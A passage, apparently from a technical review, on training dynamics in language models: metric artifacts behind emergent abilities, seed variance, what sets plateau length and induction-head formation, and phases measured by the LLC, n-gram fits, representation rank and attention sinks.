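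Suppose an answer has ten tokens and counts as correct only if every token is right. If the model gets each token right with probability p, and mistakes are independent, its accuracy is p^10:

| Probability of getting one token right | Average number of wrong tokens | Accuracy on the whole answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 5 | 0.1% |
| 0.6 | 4 | 0.6% |
| 0.7 | 3 | 2.8% |
| 0.8 | 2 | 10.7% |
| 0.9 | 1 | 34.9% |
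| 1.0 | 0 | 100% |

The model improves by the same amount from row to row, but its accuracy shows a long plateau and then a sudden jump. Multiple-choice accuracy can also make gradual improvement look sudden, because the score doesn't change until the model ranks the right option above the others.

Schaeffer and colleagues found this pattern in the arithmetic of GPT-3 models. Accuracy appeared to jump as models got larger, but the number of wrong tokens fell smoothly. When they used more test questions, even small models scored above chance. In BIG-Bench, a large collection of tests, more than 92% of the abilities that others had labelled emergent appeared under one of two all-or-nothing metrics.

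They do not claim that models never acquire abilities suddenly. The survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025) disputes that the claimed abilities "evaporate" in their results, and calls their cut-off for counting an ability as emergent notably stringent.

How far the objection applies to plateaus during training depends on what each experiment measured:

| Finding | Measure | Could scoring explain the jump? |
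|---|---|---|
| Plateau in the biography task | Loss on the attribute values | No, because the loss itself is flat |
| Plateaus in moving-window sums, image labelling and Markov chains | Loss | No |
| Phase change when induction heads form | Difference in loss between two positions | No |
| Grammar in BERT | Accuracy, then continuous scores | Unlikely, because the jumps remained |
| Descriptive properties in the artificial language with 900 entities | Share of correct choices | Possibly |
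| Single prompts in Pythia | Most likely answer, and probability of the right token | Partly |

The best evidence against the objection comes from the small tasks. In the biography task, the plateau appears in the attribute loss as well as in attribute accuracy, even though only accuracy is an all-or-nothing metric.

*A Pre-Training Analogue of Grokking in Language Models* (2026) provides further evidence from grammar. It measures the log probability of an acceptable sentence minus that of an unacceptable one, a margin that can improve without a change in accuracy. For most grammatical phenomena, the margin and accuracy generally rose during the same part of training. Different phenomena improved at different checkpoints while the overall training loss fell smoothly, as the averaging argument predicts.

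The Pythia result is harder to judge. Baherwani and colleagues answer the objection by noting that the probability of the right token also jumps. Probability is continuous, but it can still make steady progress look sudden. If the loss on that token fell by one nat per checkpoint from 6 to 1, its probability would rise from 0.2% to 0.7%, 1.8%, 5%, 14% and 37%. A plot of the loss would be a better test, particularly for the period before the jump, when the probability is close to zero.

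### When seeds split into two groups

The metric objection depends on performance changing smoothly underneath an all-or-nothing score. Zhao, Qin and colleagues tested this in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) by training many models that differed only in their seeds. In one experiment, they trained 200 models of each size to add numbers of up to 35 digits, then tested them on 40-digit numbers. At many sizes, the models formed two groups, one that added the longer numbers well and one that did not.

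Zhao and colleagues still found the two groups when they replaced accuracy with a continuous measure, the highest loss on any token of the answer. All-or-nothing scoring therefore can't have caused the split.

This is another way an ability can appear suddenly as models get larger. Suppose 40% of runs succeed at one size and 60% at the next. The chance of success has risen only moderately, but the typical run now succeeds instead of failing. A developer who trains one model of each size could easily see no ability in the first and a strong ability in the second. With other seeds, the two models could show no difference.

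Training a large model from scratch 80 times would be too expensive, so for larger models Zhao and colleagues started from trained Qwen2.5 models. They reset the weights of the last attention layer and the output layer to random values, then trained the models further on mixtures of news text and questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice benchmark with four options per question. They used 80 seeds for each mixture.

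When MMLU made up 5% of the mixture, most versions of the 0.5-billion-parameter model scored near zero. At 10%, some scored near zero and the rest scored at least 25%, the level of guessing. Above 20%, all scored around 25% or higher. The 1.5-billion-parameter model consistently reached that level with the 10% mixture.

A score near zero means that the model didn't produce a valid option, so the split largely reflects whether the model learned the test's format, and less what it knows. The distribution of the loss on the answers across seeds also had more than one peak, which was unlikely to be due to chance according to a statistical test. The distribution of the loss on the training text had a single smooth peak. Seeds with very different abilities can therefore have similar overall losses.

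The PolyPythias runs show a milder version of this. Van der Wal and colleagues found that average benchmark accuracy was usually similar across seeds, with two outliers among the 50 runs, both with 410 million parameters. However, the models agreed only moderately on individual answers, so models with similar averages could still differ in which questions they got right. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, their agreement was about 0.7 around step 1,000 and then settled at about 0.5.

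*Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds* (2025) finds that models trained with different seeds also differ in their predictions for ordinary text, most of all for rare tokens. Their predictions diverge more on nouns, verbs and adjectives than on words such as "the" and "of". A skill that matters for only a few rare words has little effect on the overall loss, so two runs could learn it at very different times and still have almost the same loss curves.

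## What sets the length of a plateau and the moment a circuit forms?

Two training runs that differ only in their seed can learn the same skill thousands of steps apart. The typical timing is more predictable, because it depends on how often the data repeat and how many tokens the model processes per step.

### When some people appear more often than others

In the standard biography experiment, every invented person appears equally often. Zucchet and colleagues also trained models on uneven data, drawing the i-th person with probability proportional to i^(−α), where α = 0 gives the equal frequencies of the standard experiment. With α = 1, the second person appears half as often as the first and the tenth a tenth as often. Word frequencies in ordinary text roughly follow this pattern, called Zipf's law.

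Applied to the standard run, which has about 2 million biographies of 64,000 people, the formula gives these numbers:

| α | Share of biographies about the most common 1% of people | Biographies of the least common person |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 32 |
| 0.6 | 15% | 13 |
| 0.8 | 33% | 7 |
| 1 | 60% | 3 |

The plateau became shorter as α increased, and it was shortest with α between 0.6 and 0.8 for every population size. Above that range it lengthened again, probably because the model overfitted to the few people who dominated its data. Larger populations still had longer plateaus.

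Uneven data help because an attention pattern that finds the name works for every name. The model can learn the pattern from a few hundred people who appear very often, then use it for everyone else. This fits the earlier finding that the plateau is shorter when the population is smaller, since in uneven data a small group appears much more often than the rest.

The drawback is that the model learns facts about rare people slowly after the plateau, and these facts eventually make up most of the remaining loss. Everyone has six attributes, however often they appear, so the most common 1% of people account for only 1% of the facts. The plateau's length therefore depends mainly on the most common people, but the least common largely determine how fast the model learns afterwards.

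The best α for the final loss depends on which of these matters more. With a large population or a short run, the plateau takes up much of training, and Zucchet and colleagues got the lowest loss with more uneven data. With fewer people or more steps, more even data worked better.

Zucchet and colleagues got similar benefits from a simpler kind of imbalance, with a group of "celebrities" appearing up to 16 times as often as everyone else. Allen-Zhu and Li had already reported that celebrities help a model learn facts. The effect may have been larger in Allen-Zhu and Li's experiment because everyone else had only one biography, whereas Zucchet and colleagues wrote a new one each time a person appeared.

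### Starting with a subset of people

If uneven data help early and even data help later, a model might learn more by switching from one to the other. Zucchet and colleagues trained first on a subset of the people and then on everyone equally. They call this a warm-up, though it changes the data rather than the learning rate.

The tested schedules used subsets of 2,000 to 32,000 people and several durations. The best schedules beat both evenly distributed data and the best fixed power law, especially for large populations. With 128,000 people and 16,000 training steps, the model reached an attribute accuracy of 94.92%.

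At this population size, long warm-ups with large subsets gave the best results, so the model might have done just as well if it had never been trained on some of the people. To test this, Zucchet and colleagues trained another model on only 83,000 people. It got 97.72% of their attributes right, but this is equivalent to only 63.26% for the full 128,000. The warm-up model learned about as many facts as a perfect model of 121,000 people would, compared with 81,000 people for the other model.

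This result also supports the idea that attention patterns transfer from one group of people to another. Zucchet and colleagues ran only one seed per setting and chose the best of 20 schedules, so the score may be slightly too high. But their results varied so little between seeds that this can't explain a gap of more than 30 percentage points. They may also have underestimated the benefit, because the best settings for 128,000 people seemed to lie outside the range they tried.

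The method resembles curriculum learning, in which a model trains on easy examples before hard ones, except that the biographies are equally difficult throughout and only the number of people changes. Zucchet and colleagues fixed the length of each warm-up in advance, but they suggest that a training program could end it automatically when the plateau ends.

### Repeating the relevant token within a sequence

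Zucchet, D'Angelo and colleagues studied repetition in their regression task, where the model must find one relevant vector among T and transform it correctly. In one version, the relevant vector appears B times in the sequence, always at the same positions. Uniform attention then gives it a share of B/T instead of 1/T. Training therefore makes larger corrections to both the weights and the attention scores from the start, so improvements in each begin to speed up learning in the other sooner.

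In the simplified model, the length of the plateau followed

1.51 × T^0.99 × B^(−0.99) × d^0.49

where d is the number of dimensions. The plateau therefore shrinks roughly as 1/B. With T = 512 and d = 64, four copies of the relevant vector reduce it from about 5,600 units of time to 1,400. What matters is the ratio T/B, so a sequence of 512 vectors with four relevant ones is about as hard to learn from as a sequence of 128 with one.

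A two-layer transformer showed the same effect, but more weakly, with exponents of 0.80 for T and −0.80 for B. Doubling the number of copies therefore shortens its plateau by 43% instead of 50%.

### Reusing a token across sequences

Repetition can also occur across the data as a whole, as when many texts mention the same famous person. To imitate this, Zucchet, D'Angelo and colleagues replaced the relevant vector with one fixed vector in a share p of the sequences. The plateau in the simplified model was then proportional to

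(√d × T / √(p²d + (1 − p)²))^1.02

The table shows how long this makes the plateau compared with data that have no such repetition.

| Share p with the fixed vector | Plateau at d = 64 | Plateau at d = 256 |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 97% | 80% |
| 10% | 83% | 54% |
| 20% | 55% | 30% |
| 50% | 24% | 12% |

This kind of repetition works less directly than extra copies within a sequence. The model has to learn to transform vectors in all d dimensions, but it soon learns to transform the one vector it sees repeatedly. Attending to the relevant position then improves many of its predictions, so attention to that position grows. The extra attention helps the model learn to transform every other vector. The benefit is larger with more dimensions because the model would otherwise have more to learn. The plateau was also shorter when the model was tested on sequences without the fixed vector.

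The advantage is temporary because the model sees the other vectors less often, so its final progress on them is slower, just as the biography model is slower to learn about rare people. Reuse across sequences also shortened the plateau in the two-layer transformer, and the effect was larger with more dimensions. However, a power law no longer fitted the results well, partly because it was harder to tell where the plateau ended.

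Charton and Kempe (2024) found a related effect in arithmetic that the biography and regression studies both cite. They trained transformers on a mixture in which some examples appeared far more often than others, and the models learned certain tasks much faster. The learning curves had many plateaus, and repetition shortened them. Their models saw the same examples repeatedly, whereas the people who appeared often in the biography experiment had a new biography each time. Zucchet and colleagues think the same principle may explain both results, but they did not test this on arithmetic.

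### When repetition teaches a shortcut

Zucchet, D'Angelo and colleagues then tried both kinds of repetition in associative recall, where the model reads pairs of tokens and has to give the partner of a final query token. They tested every model on data without repetition. Models learned up to about four times as fast when the query appeared several times in the list of pairs, and up to about twice as fast when two particular tokens were the query more often than others.

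Too much repetition had the opposite effect on the test data, although repetition always made the training loss fall faster. Consider the list "Z Y, A X, Z Y, C A" followed by the query "Z". The model could find the answer, "Y", by looking for "Z" in the list, or it could ignore the query and give the partner that occurs most often. That shortcut works whenever the query appears at least twice but fails when every pair appears once.

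Some runs with heavy repetition improved on the test data very late in training. Zucchet, D'Angelo and colleagues attribute this to the few training sequences without repetition, on which the shortcut did not work. Both studies cite an experiment with a mixture of Markov chains that showed a similar trade-off. Less variety in the training tasks shortened the plateau, but the models did worse on chains unlike those they had trained on.

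### Predicting when induction heads form

Even if the text stays the same, the training set-up affects when a circuit forms. *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining* examines two settings: the batch size B, which is the number of sequences in each step, and the context size C, which is the number of tokens in each sequence. (B here has nothing to do with the number of copies in the regression task.)

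The researchers trained GPT-2 models with 50, 125 and 350 million parameters, each on 1 billion tokens of web text. They also used checkpoints of six Pythia models with up to 6.9 billion parameters. For each model, they found the head with the highest prefix-matching score at every checkpoint and fitted three straight segments to the resulting curve. They took the first bend, where the score begins to rise quickly, as the moment of emergence.

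Across 35 models, this moment followed

updates = e^13.26 / (B^0.37 × C^0.62)

where an update is one training step and e^13.26 is about 574,000. Multiplying the result by B × C gives the number of tokens. Here are two examples:

- With B = 16 and C = 1,024, the denominator is 2.79 × 73.5, or about 205. Induction heads should begin to form after about 2,800 updates. Each update covers 16,384 tokens, so this is 46 million tokens.
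- With B = 1,024 and C = 2,048, as in Pythia, the denominator is 13.0 × 113, or about 1,470. The formula gives about 390 updates. Each covers 2.1 million tokens, for a total of about 820 million.

The second model needs about a seventh as many updates as the first but 18 times as many tokens. According to the formula, doubling the batch size reduces updates by 23% and increases tokens by 55%, and doubling the context size reduces updates by 35% and increases tokens by 30%. So changing the settings can make induction heads form after fewer updates but more tokens.

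These dates are earlier than some in the literature, partly because they mark the start of the rise. Olsson and colleagues, for example, gave a token range for the whole phase change.

### How accurate is the formula?

The predicted and observed numbers of tokens correlated at 0.986, which makes the formula look more accurate than it is. Both numbers include the factor B × C, which varied enormously between models, so they would correlate strongly even if the formula predicted the number of updates only moderately well. A better test is to fit the formula to 28 models and predict the number of updates for the other seven. In five such tests, the formula explained between 77% and 93% of the variation.

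For six combinations of settings, the researchers trained three seeds each. The seeds agreed closely, and their averages can be compared with the formula:

| Batch size | Context size | Updates predicted | Updates observed | Tokens observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 64 | 15,600 | 20,300 | 21 million |
| 16 | 256 | 6,600 | 6,700 | 28 million |
| 16 | 1,024 | 2,800 | 3,200 | 53 million |
| 16 | 2,048 | 1,800 | 2,900 | 94 million |
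| 128 | 1,024 | 1,300 | 970 | 127 million |
| 512 | 1,024 | 780 | 810 | 426 million |

The formula gives the right order of magnitude, but its largest error is nearly 60%. The errors also follow a pattern, because a single power law cannot describe how the effect of batch size weakens as batches grow. Raising the batch size from 16 to 128 cut the number of updates by 70%, but raising it from 128 to 512 cut it by only another 16%.

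The formula also leaves out the learning rate, which was the same in all the GPT-2 models. In the regression equations, a lower learning rate makes a plateau proportionally longer, so the constant of 574,000 probably depends on the learning rate.

Forming induction heads earlier did not always lead to a better model. With the context size fixed at 1,024, increasing the batch size improved the final loss up to a batch size of 64 and then made it worse, even though induction heads formed in fewer updates. All of these models trained on the same number of tokens, so those with very large batches had few updates left to learn everything else.

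### How much repetition do induction heads need?

An induction head is useful only if pairs of tokens recur. *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining* separates two aspects of this. Frequency is the share of tokens that have already appeared in the same context. Reliability is how often such a token is followed by the same token as before. Take the sequence

A B C D E F A B E F

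The last four of the sequence's ten tokens are repeats, so the frequency is 40%. The second A is again followed by B, and the second E by F. But the second B is followed by a different token than the first B was, and nothing follows the second F, so the reliability is two out of four, or 50%.

The researchers trained 60 models on artificial text with different combinations of the two, using word-pair statistics from web text and a context of 64 tokens. The boundary between models that formed induction heads and models that did not was roughly

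reliability = 0.156 × frequency^(−0.378)

The boundary for forming the heads is a reliability of 89% at a frequency of 1%, 37% at 10%, and 20% at 50%. It is the midpoint of a fitted curve, so some models slightly below it still formed the heads.

Reliability had more than twice the influence of frequency. This fits the earlier result that induction heads never formed at 10% reliability, since copying would then be wrong nine times out of ten.

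The exact boundary does not seem to apply to natural text. Induction heads formed in the researchers' web text even though the average reliability at a context size of 64 was only about 7%. The averages may be misleading because repetition in natural text is uneven, whereas the artificial text applied the same repetition rates to every word. Reliability varied a lot between passages of web text, and the name of a character or company may well recur with the same neighbours far more often than an ordinary word does.

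Other features of the language matter near the boundary. In a further experiment, the researchers built nine fully artificial languages and set the frequency to 10% and the reliability to 30%. Induction heads formed for only one language, in which word frequencies followed Zipf's law, each word influenced the next, and words fell into categories with similar successors.

Repetition affected timing less than the regression task might suggest. When the researchers selected natural passages with more repeated pairs, the prefix-matching score rose more steeply and ended higher, but it did not start rising significantly earlier. The rise did tend to start earlier with more repetition, and the researchers compared only a few settings, so a modest effect on timing remains possible.

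### Do longer contexts delay a circuit?

In the regression task, the plateau grows with sequence length. *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues, 2025) proves a similar result for the induction circuit. The model reads N items, each followed by its label, and then has to label one of these items when it appears again. It has two attention layers with one head each, followed by an output layer.

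Muşat and colleagues first showed that training this simplified model from zero changes only 19 independent numbers, however large the model is. By the end of training, only three had grown large, and these three make up an induction head. When they let the model adjust only these three, the induction head formed slightly sooner, so the other 16 were not needed to form it.

The three numbers develop in a fixed order:

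1. The output layer learns first. Untrained attention returns an average of all the items and labels, which includes the correct label. Its share of the average is proportional to 1/N, so this stage takes time proportional to N.
2. The second attention layer then learns to match the query with the right label. It relies on the first layer to attach each item to its label, which an untrained first layer does only weakly. Each of these weak signals contributes a factor of 1/N, so the correction is proportional to 1/N² and the time to N².
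3. The first layer learns last to attend from each label to the item before it. This happens quickly because the other two parts already work.

The total time is therefore proportional to N² when N is large, so doubling the number of pairs roughly quadruples it. This agrees fairly well with the fitted exponent of 2.25 in the associative recall experiment. The order of learning also matches Edelman and colleagues' simplified model, in which the second layer began to learn before the first.

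The proof assumes that all inputs are at right angles to one another, that the query always matches the last pair, and that training lowers the average loss in infinitely small steps. Muşat and colleagues' simulations under these conditions also showed quadratic growth.

In natural text, however, induction heads formed after fewer updates when the context was longer. This difference is partly due to measuring training time in updates rather than tokens. In the table of observed results, increasing the context size from 64 to 2,048 reduced the updates needed from 20,300 to 2,900 but increased the tokens needed from 21 million to 94 million. Measured in tokens, longer contexts delayed induction heads in natural text too.

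The rest of the explanation is what a longer context adds in each setting. In the artificial tasks, the model makes one prediction per sequence and only one earlier pair is useful for it, so more pairs only add distractions. A language model predicts every token, so longer sequences give it more to learn from in each update if the batch size stays the same.

Longer natural texts also contain more repetition. In the web text, about 1% of tokens complete a repeated pair at a context size of 64 and about 6% at 1,024, as estimated by multiplying average frequency by average reliability. In terms of the regression task, T and B increase together, so T/B may not increase much. Muşat and colleagues similarly suggest that the effective context is shorter than the actual one when related items cluster, as they do in natural language.

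Longer contexts should eventually stop helping, because the number of distractions keeps growing while the benefits level off. The results hint at this. Going from 64 to 256 tokens reduced the number of updates by two thirds, and going from 256 to 1,024 halved it, but doubling the context to 2,048 reduced it by only 11%. In another series, with a batch size of 128, induction heads even seemed to form later at the largest context sizes. The researchers think the right token had become harder to find, but call this only a plausible account. If they are right, the formula works only up to a certain context length.

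### Does model size matter?

Model size doesn't appear in the formula because it had no significant effect on any of the four measures. For the prefix-matching score, the results are compatible with a model ten times larger needing anywhere from about a quarter fewer updates to about a third more. Zucchet and colleagues also found that, in models from 44 to 400 million parameters, the length of the biography plateau depended more on the data than on model size.

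Yet Baherwani and colleagues found that larger Pythia models learned to copy a string earlier on average. The two results concern different events. The formula predicts when one head begins to attend to the right token, which for Pythia is at about step 390. Baherwani and colleagues measured when a model first answered a prompt correctly, mostly using checkpoints 1,000 steps apart. Much of what they measured must therefore have happened after induction heads had begun to form. A larger model could begin to attend to the right token at the same time as a small one and still get from a weak attention pattern to a correct answer sooner.

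*Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining* reports that a model trained with a batch size of 512 seemed to have failed to learn the task when judged by its accuracy on repeated random tokens, even though it had suddenly begun to rank the right token much higher among possible answers.

This may not be the whole explanation, because model size did not significantly affect when accuracy began to rise either. The range of sizes could also matter, since the formula uses models with at least 50 million parameters, while Baherwani and colleagues included Pythia models with 14 and 31 million. More heads might also help with skills that are harder to discover than copying, as they did in their parity task. To settle the question, researchers would need to measure attention patterns and answers in the same runs, at closely spaced checkpoints.

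Training time can also make model size seem more important than it is. Developers often train larger models for longer, so an ability that appears only in the larger model may have needed more steps. Zucchet and colleagues suggest this may explain why some abilities seem to emerge with scale. Longer training cannot explain the difference in Pythia, where models of all sizes trained for the same number of steps.

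### From small experiments to large training runs

The evidence for these effects comes mostly from small models. The study that produced the induction head formula trained models of up to 350 million parameters and used Pythia for larger ones. All six Pythia models had the same batch size and context size, so they are a good test of whether model size matters but provide little evidence about how those two settings affect large models. Many other public models have no checkpoints early enough to help. The first OLMo checkpoint, for instance, comes after about 4 billion tokens, when induction heads have probably already formed.

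Zucchet and colleagues tested their warm-up schedule on a 44-million-parameter model and describe the result as preliminary and specific to the task. For language model training, they propose starting with synthetic data, since the model will not retain facts it sees before the plateau ends, and reducing the variety of the data whenever performance on a task stops improving. The second proposal could be difficult to apply because a language model learns many skills at different times, and data that help it leave one plateau might slow its progress on other skills.

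Zucchet, D'Angelo and colleagues also say that their ideas need testing at a larger scale and on more realistic data. They speculate that some developers may already benefit from reduced variety when they add computer code at particular points in training, because code has less varied syntax than other text. But they also cite evidence that repeated data can cause overfitting when pretraining large language models. Another reason for caution is that extra copying practice did not reliably improve few-shot learning in Sabry and Belz's experiment.

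## Which phases appear when a whole pretraining run is measured?

Most studies described so far follow one skill or one circuit. Other researchers measure the whole model at many checkpoints and divide training into phases. The phases they find depend on whether they measure how the loss responds to small changes in the weights, how closely predictions follow simple word statistics, how the internal vectors spread out, or what each attention head does.

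### Stages in the shape of the loss

In *Loss Landscape Degeneracy Drives Stagewise Development in Transformers*, Hoogland, Wang and colleagues (2024) used the local learning coefficient (LLC) to divide a small language model's training into stages. Roughly, the LLC is lower when there is more freedom to change a model's weights slightly without raising its loss.

For the exact definition, take weights at the bottom of a valley in the loss landscape, and collect all nearby settings whose loss is at most ε above the minimum. As ε approaches zero, the volume of this region shrinks approximately as

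V(ε) ≈ c × ε^λ × (ln(1/ε))^(m−1)

where c and m are constants and λ is the LLC. Here are three examples with two weights, x and y, and m = 1:

| Loss above the minimum | Region within ε | LLC | Volume left when ε shrinks to a hundredth |
|---|---|---|---|
| x² + y² | A disc of area πε | 1 | 1% |
| x² | A strip of width 2ε^(1/2) | 1/2 | 10% |
| x⁴ | A strip of width 2ε^(1/4) | 1/4 | 32% |

In the last two rows, y has no effect on the loss, so it adds nothing to the LLC. In the last row, x also has less effect on the loss near the minimum. Hoogland and colleagues call a landscape with a lower LLC more degenerate, and they treat the LLC as a measure of the model's complexity.

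This volume is impossible to calculate directly for a language model, so they estimated the LLC at each checkpoint with a random walk through nearby weights. The walk prefers weights with a low loss and stays close to the checkpoint:

estimated λ = nβ × (average loss during the walk − loss at the checkpoint)

Here n is the number of data samples and β sets how strongly the walk is biased toward low loss. If many nearby settings have low loss, the walk reaches them easily and the estimate is low. Strictly, the LLC is defined only at a minimum, which a model in the middle of training has not reached. Hoogland and colleagues still got stable estimates throughout training by keeping the walk close to the checkpoint.

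They placed a boundary between stages wherever the LLC briefly stopped changing. This idea comes from Bayesian statistics, where, for n data samples, the most probable region of weights is roughly the one with the lowest value of

n × loss + λ × ln n

Suppose one region has a loss of 2.0 and an LLC of 10, and another has a loss of 1.9 and an LLC of 50. The Bayesian posterior favors the simpler region until n reaches about 3,230, and the more accurate one after that. A model that learned this way would stay in one region for a while and then move quickly to a more complex one. Ordinary training is not Bayesian inference, so this is only an analogy.

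The model had two attention layers, no feed-forward layers and about 3 million parameters. It trained for 50,000 steps on part of the Pile, the text collection that Pythia also trained on. The LLC curve gave five stages:

| Stage | Steps | What Hoogland and colleagues found |
|---|---|---|
| LM1 | 0–900 | Predictions come close to the frequencies of word pairs |
| LM2 | 900–6,500 | The model learns common sequences of three and four tokens and starts to use position |
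| LM3 | 6,500–8,500 | Previous-token heads form, and the LLC falls |
| LM4 | 8,500–17,000 | Induction heads form, and in-context learning improves |
| LM5 | 17,000–50,000 | No major change identified |

At the end of LM1, the model was only 0.3 nats worse than the true pair frequencies at predicting which token follows which. During LM2, the heads that later formed the induction circuit began to use shared directions in the residual stream, before there was any sign of the circuit in their attention patterns or the model's outputs. The circuit therefore began to form a stage earlier than attention patterns alone would suggest.

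The fall in the LLC during LM3 is harder to explain, because we would expect increases from the Bayesian example. By this measure, the model became simpler while it was building a new circuit. Hoogland and colleagues suggest that interactions between heads might be responsible. In a transformer they trained on a regression task, the LLC also fell late in training, while many weights in the normalisation layers (which rescale the residual stream) went to zero. This would make the output insensitive to many other weights, which could explain part of the fall in that model.

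Hoogland and colleagues set the boundaries using the LLC alone, without choosing any skills in advance, and other seeds gave similar boundaries. Matching the stages to learned skills was less objective, because they looked for changes that fitted each stage after they had the boundaries. The previous-token scores, for instance, rose through both LM3 and LM4. Hoogland and colleagues do not claim that the stages are universal, or that changes in the LLC cause the changes in behaviour.

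*Embryology of a Language Model* examines the same model head by head. It measures how the overall loss and each token's probability change when one head's weights vary slightly. If the variations that raise the loss also make a token less probable, the head probably helps to predict that token. Repeating this for each head gives every token in its context 16 numbers, and a two-dimensional plot puts tokens with similar numbers close together.

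In these plots, tokens that an induction head could predict separated from the others as the circuit formed. A group of spaces and line breaks also separated, which the researchers attribute to a previously unnoticed structure for counting such tokens. This structure started to appear during LM2 and LM3 but didn't produce a stage of its own, so the LLC boundaries can miss things the model is learning. The plots were similar across four seeds. At the end of training, though, a single direction accounted for 95% of the variation between tokens, and it mainly reflected whether the heads in general favoured or opposed the token. The remaining 5% included the separation of the induction tokens.

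### From word frequency to longer patterns

The small model learned word pairs before longer sequences, and much larger models do something similar. Michaelov, Levy and Bergen (2025), in *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale*, tested more than 1,400 checkpoints, including checkpoints of Pythia models with 14 million to 12 billion parameters. They recorded the probability each model assigned to tens of thousands of words in ordinary sentences that did not appear in its training data.

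They then tried to predict these probabilities from simple statistics. An n-gram is a sequence of n words, and an n-gram probability is an estimate, from counts in the training text, of how likely a word is after the n − 1 words before it. A 1-gram probability is just the word's frequency. At each checkpoint, they fitted the equation

log probability from the model ≈ a × log frequency + b × log 5-gram probability + c × similarity + constant

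Similarity compares a vector for the word with the average vector of the words before it, using word vectors from a separate model. The coefficients changed in three phases:

1. The weight on frequency rises sharply, and so does the weight on similarity. The weight on 5-grams stays near zero or dips slightly below it.
2. The weight on frequency falls and the weight on 5-grams rises.
3. The changes slow down and the weights begin to settle.

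At the frequency peak, the equation explained 86–98% of the variation in the models' log probabilities. At that point, the models mostly gave common words a higher probability. The fit then declined, most in the largest models, but after the earliest steps it never fell below 50%. When Michaelov and colleagues tested n-grams of each length separately, the models' predictions best matched the frequency of single words first, then of word pairs, and so on up to five-word sequences.

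Even a model with perfect understanding would usually give common words and familiar continuations a higher probability, so a fit of 50% does not mean that half of a trained model is a table of n-grams. The early figure is more informative, because if n-gram statistics almost entirely explain a model's predictions, the model can't yet be using much else.

Michaelov and colleagues also trained small Pythia, Mamba and RWKV models, with six seeds for each architecture. Pythia is a transformer, while Mamba and RWKV have no attention heads. Models with the same seed saw the same text in the same order. All three architectures went through the same phases, and from step 80 onwards their log probabilities correlated at 0.93 or higher.

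These phases therefore cannot depend on attention heads, and models with very different circuits could go through the same sequence. Michaelov and colleagues suggest that next-word prediction may be the main cause, since any model trained on it can lower its loss by learning frequencies first. However, the Mamba and RWKV models had at most 169 million parameters and trained on only about 2 billion tokens. The test also used single sentences, in which few word pairs recur, so it would probably miss most of the effect of induction heads.

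Models enter the phases after different amounts of text. The Pythia models processed about 2 million tokens per step. The models trained on another text collection, OpenWebText, processed about half a million per step and generally entered the phases in fewer steps, so they generally needed less than a quarter as many tokens. Larger Pythia models generally entered the phases earlier than smaller ones, but the reverse was true for the two sizes of GPT-2 that Michaelov and colleagues tested.

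### How many directions the model uses

The early collapse that Li and colleagues found in Pythia and OLMo-2 is the first of three phases in how models represent text. Their main measure of how many directions the hidden states effectively use is called RankMe. If p_i is the share of the total variance along direction i, then

RankMe = exp(−Σ p_i ln p_i)

If four directions each account for 25% of the variance, RankMe is 4. If one accounts for 97% and the other three for 1% each, RankMe is about 1.2. The second measure, α-ReQ, describes how fast the variance drops from one direction to the next, assuming that the variance along direction i is proportional to i^(−α). When α is 1, the tenth direction has a tenth of the variance of the first. A larger α means the variance is more concentrated.

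Li and colleagues call the collapse the warm-up phase. RankMe then grows two- to threefold in an "entropy-seeking" phase and shrinks again in a "compression-seeking" phase, as the variance concentrates in fewer directions. They found this sequence in Pythia models from 160 million to 12 billion parameters and in OLMo-2 models with 1 billion and 7 billion. The larger OLMo-2 model seemed to expand and compress again later in training, so there may be more than three phases.

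Pythia's answers to general-knowledge questions increasingly matched an n-gram model during the entropy-seeking phase, and the match peaked near the end of that phase. The n-gram model predicts each token from the longest run of preceding tokens that also occurs in the training data, which was five tokens or fewer in about 89% of cases. Accuracy on SciQ, a set of multiple-choice science questions, improved in both of the later phases. Accuracy on the general-knowledge questions, where Pythia has to produce the answer itself, rose mostly during compression.

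The evidence that compression produces this ability is mainly correlational, as Li and colleagues acknowledge, and one of their tests complicates the link. When they removed the ten directions with the most variance from a trained Pythia 1B, accuracy on SciQ hardly changed, going from 83.8% to 84.9%. When they kept only those ten, it dropped to 22.5%, about what a model would get by guessing among four options. The directions in which variance becomes concentrated are therefore not enough to answer the questions, and the model needs many of the weaker ones.

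Li and colleagues reproduced all three phases in a toy model that turns inputs into vectors with one linear layer and classifies them with another. Compression occurred only when some classes were more common than others and the vectors had fewer dimensions than there were classes. Language models meet both conditions. Common classes separated first, and the vectors spread out as the model became more confident about those classes. Rare classes then had to share the existing directions, which concentrated the variance. The toy model has no attention, so these phases, like the behavioural ones, don't prove that an attention circuit is forming.

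### Attention sinks form later than induction heads

To find out when attention circuits form, researchers have to examine the heads themselves. Xu did so for Pythia 1B, OLMo 1B and OLMoE in a single-author preprint. The test sequences contained a pair of random tokens and later repeated the first of them. Xu measured how much attention each head gave, from the repeated token, to the token an induction head should attend to, and divided this by the attention that token would get if attention were spread evenly over the sequence. Xu classified a head as an induction head if this ratio was at least 50, and as an attention sink if the ratio for the first token of the sequence was at least 30.

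Attention weights must sum to one, so a head has to attend somewhere even when no token is useful to it. A common explanation of attention sinks is that attending to the first token lets a head have almost no effect. The table shows the first checkpoint, among those Xu examined, at which each milestone appeared.

| Model | Three induction heads | Sinks make up 10% of heads | Sinks make up half of heads |
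|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1B | 6 billion tokens | 6 billion | 300 billion |
| OLMo 1B | 23 billion | 264 billion | 264 billion |
| OLMoE | 20 billion | 41 billion | 419 billion |

Xu reports an 11.5-fold gap between induction heads and sinks in OLMo and a 21-fold gap in OLMoE, comparing the first three induction heads with the point at which half of all heads are sinks. In OLMoE, sinks had already reached 10% of heads at 41 billion tokens, only about twice the token count for induction heads. But OLMoE already had its induction heads at its first public checkpoint, and they may have formed earlier, so the true gap could be larger. The order in which induction heads and sinks appear is therefore more reliable than the size of the gap.

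OLMo's sinks rose from 7% of heads at 117 billion tokens to 70% at 264 billion, the next checkpoint examined. The increase could have been quite gradual, despite looking abrupt, because the two checkpoints are 147 billion tokens apart, about half of Pythia's entire training. Pythia's sinks increased more evenly, from 11% of heads at 6 billion tokens to 46% at 80 billion and 58% at the end.

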